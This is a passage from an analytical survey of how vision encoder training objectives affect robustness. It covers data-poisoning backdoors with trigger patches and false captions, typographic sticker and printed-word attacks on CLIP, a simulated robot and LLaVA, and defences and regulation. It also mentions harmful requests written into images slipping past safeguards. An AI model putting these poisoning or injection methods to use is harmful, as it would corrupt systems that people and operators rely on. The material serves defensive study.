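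They also planted backdoors, which make a model misclassify any picture that contains a certain mark, called a trigger. They pasted a small checkerboard patch onto various photographs and captioned them all as the target object. With 300 such images, 0.01% of the dataset, the backdoor worked half the time in zero-shot classification. Pairs of pictures with the patch then had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs.

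Carlini and Terzis point out that earlier backdoors in supervised models needed about 1% of the training data. Those attacks kept the labels correct, while Carlini and Terzis's attacker writes false captions. Part of the hundredfold difference therefore comes from the attacker's control over the captions, and a supervised dataset with unchecked labels would give an attacker similar control.

Attackers can also exploit the text encoder. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons captions so that a search containing a trigger phrase retrieves pictures from a category the attacker chose.

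Poisoned captions can be easy to find. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found that general methods for spotting outliers detect CLIP backdoor examples with high accuracy, although some detectors built for supervised learning fail. It also reports that CC3M, a public set of web images and captions, contains an unintended backdoor that a popular open-source CLIP model had learned.

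### Poisoned pictures

Image-only training rewards the model for finding whatever two views of a picture share, and an attacker can exploit this without any captions to falsify. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) did so by pasting a small coloured square on half the training pictures of one category, such as Rottweilers. The altered pictures numbered about 650, or 0.5% of the dataset. After training, they fitted a classifier to the model's embeddings of clean, labelled images. They then pasted the square on 5,000 test images and counted how many the classifier wrongly assigned to the target category. The table gives averages over ten categories.

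| Method | Training task | Wrong answers, clean training | Wrong answers, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | match two views | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | match views and similar images | 13 | 830 |
| MoCo v2 | match views, separate other images | 23 | 461 |
| MAE | reconstruct hidden patches | 13 | 82 |
| RotNet | predict how an image was rotated | 49 | 63 |
| Jigsaw | work out the order of image pieces | 47 | 58 |

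Saha and colleagues suggest that the square is easy to match because it looks almost the same in every view. The model learns to detect it, and because the square appears only with Rottweilers, its embedding moves towards theirs. This resembles the earlier experiment in which a contrastive model learned overlaid digits at the expense of objects.

Another possible explanation was that one crop contains the square and the other only the dog, so matching the crops links the square to the dog. But putting the square in only one of the two views reduced wrong answers from 461 to 52, so the attack seems to need the square in both.

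The table is good evidence that training a model to match views leaves it open to this attack, but it doesn't reliably rank the objectives. BYOL, MSF and MoCo v2 used the same architecture and images, yet their results varied widely between categories (from 289 to 3,682 wrong answers for BYOL). RotNet and Jigsaw learned such poor features that their classifiers were only about 20% accurate even on clean images. MAE used a different architecture, and the researchers retrained the whole encoder on labelled images instead of only fitting a classifier, which could have weakened the backdoor.

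The two attacks differ much less in the number of poisoned images, 300 for captions and 650 for pictures, than in the percentage of the dataset. Poisoning 0.01% was enough in the caption study, while the attack using pictures stopped working at about 0.05%. Carlini and Terzis, who poisoned captions, used a dataset more than 20 times as large, and their results suggest that the number needed doesn't grow in proportion to the dataset. Saha and colleagues also expected that a few hundred images might be enough in a larger collection. Anyone could add such pictures to the public Instagram posts that DINOv3 learned from, but the effect on a model of that size is unknown.

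For a while, image-only training seemed as if it might resist subtler backdoors. Existing attacks worked less well on image-only models than on supervised ones, and *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) asked whether this resistance was inherent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, traced part of it to the way images are altered during training. Invisible triggers designed for supervised models often resemble the colour changes and blurring that image-only training teaches a model to ignore. Triggers designed to differ from those alterations worked and stayed invisible.

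In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) strengthened the attack by arranging the trigger and the target object within each poisoned picture to exploit random cropping. Models therefore resisted early attacks partly because the attackers used methods designed for another training objective.

Developers can remove some of these backdoors after training. Saha and colleagues trained a new network to imitate a poisoned MoCo v2 on a set of clean images a quarter the size of the original training set. Wrong answers fell from 1,683 to 38, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from 50.1% to 44.6%.

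### Texture and shape

Models can also rely on a visual cue that people treat as secondary. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that ImageNet classifiers tended to identify objects by texture where people use shape. The usual test combines the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Someone who knows that a model relies on texture could cause it to misclassify an object by covering the object in a pattern.

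Language seems to shift a model's preference between texture and shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested this with images whose texture and shape conflict, based on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Standard encoders mostly followed texture, while classifiers trained with added language guidance relied much more on shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that vision-language models lean towards shape by default. Mentioning texture or shape in the prompt moved their answers towards that cue with little effect on accuracy, although it did not fundamentally change which cue they relied on. These models evidently receive texture information that they don't normally use.

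In Olson and colleagues' uncontrolled comparison, the image-only model DINOv2 did better than CLIP on sketches, which have almost no surface texture. It would therefore be wrong to infer that image-only models follow texture because they lack language, although recognising a sketch is different from choosing between conflicting cues.

### Pictures that one encoder cannot tell apart

CLIP sometimes gives nearly the same embedding to pictures that look clearly different. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and a web collection for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. A system that receives only CLIP's embeddings has little information to tell the two images in such a pair apart.

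These pairs reveal gaps in CLIP, but they can't show that DINOv2 has fewer, because the search looks only for pairs that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 separates. Which pairs pass the thresholds also depends on how widely each model spreads its embeddings. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues searched in both directions with their matched CLIP and DINO, each model confused some pairs that the other separated, so the objective seems to affect which differences a model misses. There is no comparable count of how often each model fails, and current scores on questions about such pairs mostly come from complete vision-language models, which differ in much more than their encoders.

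### Attacks by objective

In the table, "controlled" means researchers compared objectives using the same architecture and training images. "Uncontrolled" means other differences could explain the result. The table includes typographic attacks for comparison.

| Attack or weakness | Caption matching | Image-only self-supervision | Label prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Uncontrolled: accuracy near zero | Controlled: contrastive training weaker than labels on small photographs | Controlled: stronger than image-only contrastive training, but still weak |
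| Poisoned training data | Uncontrolled: a few hundred false captions can be enough | Uncontrolled: works best on methods that match views | Uncontrolled: usually needs a larger share of the data |
| Misleading texture | Uncontrolled: vision-language models lean towards shape | Unknown | Uncontrolled: leans towards texture |
| Different pictures with similar embeddings | Controlled: confuses some pairs that DINO separates | Controlled: confuses some pairs that CLIP separates | Unknown |
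| Misleading written words | Uncontrolled: often works, depending on the training data | Uncontrolled: no effect on DINOv2 in one study | Unknown |

The comparison of pixel attacks on caption-trained and image-only models could be improved without training new models. Researchers could fit the same linear probe to Liu, Zhang and colleagues' CLIP and DINO, then attack both with the same budget and enough steps that adding more makes no difference. Comparing poisoning attacks would require new training runs. Researchers could add the same few hundred pictures with a trigger to both models' training data, first with accurate captions and then with false ones. The first version would measure the effect of the pictures alone, and the second would measure how much control over the captions adds.

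## Choosing an objective as a safety decision

A developer who picks a vision encoder for a product also picks its training objective. Treating that choice as a safety decision makes sense only if the developer can predict how the objective affects attacks, the effect survives any later training, and the benefit is worth any loss of performance on ordinary images.

Most evidence on typographic attacks concerns encoders by themselves. In a product, a robot's planner or a language model may use the encoder's output, and this can make a small change in the embedding matter much more or much less.

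### A robot that fetches the label

*Not What You Asked For*, published in May 2026, describes an attack by Pennsylvania State University researchers on a simulated household robot. The robot has to find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up and carry it to a named place. The standard version uses a detector called DETIC to outline and label objects. The researchers kept DETIC's outlines but used CLIP to override its labels. CLIP compares each outlined region with the name of the goal, and if the best match has a cosine similarity above 0.28, the robot treats that object as the goal. Without an attack, goal objects scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25.

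The attacker puts a sticker printed with the goal's name on a surface along the robot's route, closer to the starting point than the real object is. The researchers argue that no threshold could prevent this, because the sticker scores in the same range as the object it names.

The robot was unreliable even without stickers. It completed only 10 of 1,199 trials, and in 49 others it failed only when putting the object down. The researchers limited the test to these 59 trials so that they could attribute any wrong choice to the sticker. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them, or 68%. It took the sticker itself in 37 trials and a knife standing in front of a sticker in the other 3. In the remaining 19 trials, the viewing angle or an obstruction kept the sticker's score below the threshold. The researchers regard 68% as exact because they used every suitable trial, but if it is used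 as an estimate for similar trials, its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 78%.

The robot's design made the error worse. It stores each label in a three-dimensional map of the home and does not recheck the label before grasping. In several trials it saw the sticker early, explored, and then came back for it. The researchers suggest confirming a label from several viewpoints, distrusting regions that contain printed text, and running the classifier again just before grasping. They did not test these changes, but all three would work with any encoder.

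The study shows what a typographic attack can do to a robot, but it gives less evidence about the choice of objective. The researchers say that the standard robot, which uses DETIC alone, is not vulnerable, and that they added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on it. They did not test the standard robot with stickers, and its immunity is not obvious because DETIC represents category names with embeddings from CLIP's text encoder. The experiment therefore does not measure how much a different encoder would help.

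### When the system can tell the word from the object

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses the same type of encoder. The researchers printed "dog" on a picture of a cat. When CLIP had to choose between a caption for each animal, it could not separate the picture from the word, but LLaVA could answer questions about both. The encoder's output evidently held enough information to tell the picture and the word apart.

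CLIP also did much better when its list of captions included ones like "an image of a cat with the word dog written on top of it". On 500 ImageNet photographs with a wrong category name written on them, such captions improved results by 30% for a Base-sized CLIP and 58% for a Large one. But someone has to know the attack word to write these captions, so a real defence would need a text detector first.

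LLaVA could tell the word from the object, but that did not make it safe. Cheng and colleagues printed a wrong answer on each of 1,570 pictures and asked LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, multiple-choice questions about them. The table shows each model's accuracy with and without the printed word.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object | 97.8% → 35.6% | 97.8% → 66.4% |
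| Name a colour | 89.5% → 59.5% | 86.8% → 59.5% |
| Count objects | 74.4% → 40.0% | 84.2% → 58.4% |
| Reason with general knowledge | 88.3% → 45.7% | 83.3% → 59.4% |

Asking LLaVA to describe the picture in detail before answering made it much more accurate on attacked pictures, with no change to the encoder or its training. With the most elaborate version of this request, its average accuracy on those pictures rose from 45% to 74%, and the accuracy gap between attacked and original pictures shrank from 42 points to 18.

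Newer tests also show large differences between systems that share an encoder. Google built its Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on the same SigLIP encoder, but they scored 58%, 52% and 82% on the handwritten words in the sticky-note test by Westerhoff and colleagues. SigLIP models the size of that encoder scored 84% to 89% by themselves, so the two smaller systems did much worse than the encoder alone would suggest.

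*Read or Ignore?*, by Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), provides the clearest evidence that later training matters. They took photographs containing writing and asked about both an object and the text in each. They then added misleading words away from the existing writing. For object questions, the added word was one of the wrong options. For reading questions, it was a plausible but wrong answer, such as "Go" on a picture with a "Stop" sign.

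Four versions of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters were tested. One used the kind of step-by-step prompt Cheng and colleagues had proposed. Another was trained further on attacked object questions only, and a third on attacked questions of both kinds.

| Version | Objects, original | Objects, attacked | Reading, original | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
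| Step-by-step prompt | 86.1% | 71.4% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Trained on object questions | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Trained on both kinds | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The prompt did not help this model, although it raised the 13-billion-parameter version's accuracy on object questions under attack from 68.3% to 78.7%. Training on object questions alone nearly eliminated the errors but taught the model to ignore text, and the larger version's reading accuracy fell from 54.5% to 15.3%. Training on both object and reading questions kept the protection and slightly improved reading.

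A developer could therefore start with a caption-trained encoder, keep its ability to read and still remove most of its weakness in this test. But both trained versions may have learned that an option printed on the picture is always wrong, since they did better on attacked pictures than on the originals, and best when the added word was closest in meaning to the right answer. That rule would fail on an apple with a note that correctly says "apple". Waseda and colleagues also trained and tested on data from the same benchmark, so the protection may be weaker against other attacks.

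### Adding language to an image-only encoder

A developer who chooses DINOv2 or DINOv3 to avoid typographic attacks may still want users to search or classify images with words. The usual solution is dino.txt, which Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) describe in *DINOv2 Meets Text*. They freeze DINOv2, put two new transformer layers on top, and train those layers together with a new text encoder, using CLIP's original loss. If *c* is the class token after the new layers and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the patch vectors, the image's embedding is

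*g* = [ *c* ; (1/*n*) Σⱼ *f*ⱼ ],

which is the class token followed by the average of the patches.

This method loses little accuracy on ordinary images. Siméoni and colleagues applied it to the Large DINOv3 model and reached 82.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.6% for the DINOv2 version. In their classification and retrieval tests, the result compared well with the original CLIP and was slightly behind SigLIP 2. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit of caption matching for ordinary classification without training the main encoder on captions.

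The published evaluations do not include attacks, but there are two reasons to expect some weakness. First, the new layers learn from web captions. If those captions repeat words in the pictures, linking printed words to objects lowers the loss, provided the frozen encoder passes on legible text. Second, the patch average gives lettering another route into the embedding. In CLIP, a word reaches the embedding only through the class token, but here a note that covers 10 of 200 patches directly makes up 5% of the average. Defences that shield only the class token would not block this route.

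The right test for a safety decision is to run dino.txt itself on photographs of notes, because that is the system people would use. The test would also be easy to repeat with captions that never mention the writing in the pictures. If the attack worked only with ordinary web captions, developers could keep the benefit of the image-only encoder by choosing captions carefully.

Freezing the encoder also prevents later training from changing it. Many vision-language models do not freeze it. Brown and colleagues found that joint training on captions nearly removed the difference in reading scores between encoders first trained with different objectives. Even training on captions for text-free photographs can strengthen some of what an image-only model has learned about printed words, as Gjølbye and colleagues found with DINOv3-H.

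### Using two encoders at once

Some systems combine a caption-trained encoder with one trained only on images. *Eyes Wide Shut?*, the study that searched for pictures CLIP confuses, gave a language model features from both CLIP and DINOv2, which improved its answers about visual detail. OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, combines SigLIP with DINOv2.

A language model that receives both sets of features still gets everything the caption-trained encoder passes on about the note, including the printed word. Better features for the apple may make the right answer easier to find, but nothing forces the language model to rely on them.

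Two separate classifiers offer more protection. Let *m*₁ be the lead of "apple" over "iPod" according to CLIP and *m*₂ the lead according to a linear probe on DINOv2, both on the same scale. Averaging the scores gives the right answer whenever

*m*₁ + *m*₂ > 0.

If the note leaves CLIP with a lead of −0.02, DINOv2's lead must be more than 0.02 to correct it. The system could also refer a picture to a person when the two classifiers disagree, but this would send some ordinary pictures to a person too. If one classifier is right on 95% of ordinary pictures and the other on 90%, they will disagree on 5% to 15%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

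This arrangement works only if the second encoder doesn't make the same mistake. DINOv2 is a reasonable candidate, since Wang and Ma found that the meaning of an added word did not affect its predictions. DINOv3-H is a worse candidate, because its embeddings of printed words align with objects about as strongly as CLIP's.

### The case for choosing by objective

Choosing an objective for safety works best when the system has no use for text. *Dyslexify* gives the example of a model that classifies skin lesions, for which any word in the picture is at best a distraction. A developer could build such a classifier on DINOv2 and train it on photographs that contain no writing. There would then be no known way for the word "benign" in a picture to make the model favour the label "benign". Unlike blurring, this protection does not depend on a text detector.

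Differences in what models represent can also guide the choice. Comparisons on the same images suggest that caption training helps models distinguish makes of car, while image-only training helps with colour and orientation. Someone building a system to judge the angle of a machine part therefore has little reason to prefer a caption-trained encoder. An image-only encoder may reduce exposure to typographic attacks without making the system worse at its task.

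### The case against

The objective alone is a poor predictor of a model's vulnerability to attack. Westerhoff and colleagues found that data filtering alone made a large difference between CLIP models with the same loss. Image-only models differ just as much in word–object alignment. A developer who swapped DINOv2 for DINOv3-H to gain accuracy would keep the same type of objective but could lose DINOv2's protection.

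This suggests separating the choice of an encoder from the choice of a training objective, which people tend to treat as one decision. Choosing a particular encoder after testing it can be a sound safety measure. It is much riskier to choose an objective for a new training run and expect the same resistance, because the images and the size of the model will also affect what the model learns.

Many products also need to read text. A household robot may need to tell two medicine bottles apart by their labels, and a self-driving car must obey a road sign but ignore an advertisement that shows one. An encoder that discards text avoids occasional errors under attack, but it leaves these products permanently unable to read.

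The choice may also shift the risk instead of reducing it. Image-only encoders also fail under small pixel changes, and methods that match altered views of a picture are vulnerable to poisoned training images that share a repeated mark. An operator worried about people holding up notes to a camera may accept that trade-off, but one who trains on public uploads may not, since attackers could upload poisoned images.

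On present evidence, all three conditions hold only for an encoder that someone has tested, kept frozen, and used for a task without text. Even then, the prediction depends more on measurements of that encoder than on its training objective.

### Other ways to reduce the risk

A developer can also act at several points other than the choice of objective. One newer option is an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image, as described in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026). The instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" made the encoder significantly more accurate on pictures with misleading words. Other instructions made it represent the text, so the same encoder can be used for recognizing objects and for reading text.

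The table compares the main options, with the most relevant results for each.

| Option | What the developer needs | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove training images with text | A new training run | 33 points gained by CLIP | The model learns to read less |
| Switch off attention heads | The encoder's weights | 8 to 36 points gained by CLIP, under 2 in vision-language models | Classifiers read less well |
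| Train the whole system to read or ignore | Its weights and suitable examples | 24 points gained by LLaVA-1.5 | May cover only familiar attacks |
| Instruct the encoder | An encoder built for it | Better accuracy under attack | Someone must know when to ignore text |
| Combine encoders | Two encoders | Better answers about visual detail | The language model still receives the word |

The gains were measured on different tests, so they can't be used to rank the options. Switching off heads in vision-language models helps only slightly, but it also does little harm. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* reports that it changed accuracy on ordinary questions by only −0.3 to +0.6 points.

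Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share *q* of images carry an attack, and a defence loses *c* points of accuracy on ordinary images and gains *g* points on attacked ones. It reduces the total number of errors only if

*q* > *c* / (*c* + *g*).

A hypothetical defence might lower accuracy by 0.5 points on ordinary images and raise it by 15 points on attacked ones. It would reduce total errors if more than about 3% of images were attacked, which is far more than most systems are likely to receive. But attackers choose errors that do damage. If each of these errors does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one, the defence would reduce total harm if more than about 1 image in 3,000 were attacked. The same calculation applies to a change of objective, once someone has measured the loss *c* and the gain *g* for the encoders being compared.

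Whichever option a developer picks, the finished system needs its own test. When Westerhoff and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder that was much more robust when tested alone, the system did not become more robust. A useful test would show each scene in three versions, with a blank note, a misleading word and a correct word, and ask about both the object and the text. The version with the correct word would show whether the model has only learned to reject any printed text.

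Such a test also needs enough pictures. If a system makes no errors on *n* attacked pictures, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 pictures. This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who tries many words and keeps the most effective one can succeed more often.

### What the law and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err, such as a misleading note. The article sets no minimum score and does not mention training objectives, so a provider may use any objective if the resulting system is robust enough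 for its purpose.

The training objective belongs in the technical documentation that Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists for high-risk systems. There, providers explain their key design choices, what the system is designed to optimise for, and how they used pre-trained components from others. A provider who relies on an image-only encoder for protection could say so there, but would still need test results to support the claim.

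The 2025 edition of the adversarial machine learning taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary guidance. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by when they occur in the model's life. Under this taxonomy, a note that changes a classifier's label is an evasion attack, and false captions in the training data are poisoning. It also describes defences, such as training on attacked examples, and their limits, but it does not recommend one pre-training objective over another.

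Printed words can cause a vision-language model to mislabel an image, and Gjølbye and colleagues point out that harmful requests written in an image can also get past a system's safeguards. An encoder that passes every test with the apple and its note could still transmit such a request, so a developer has to test for it separately.
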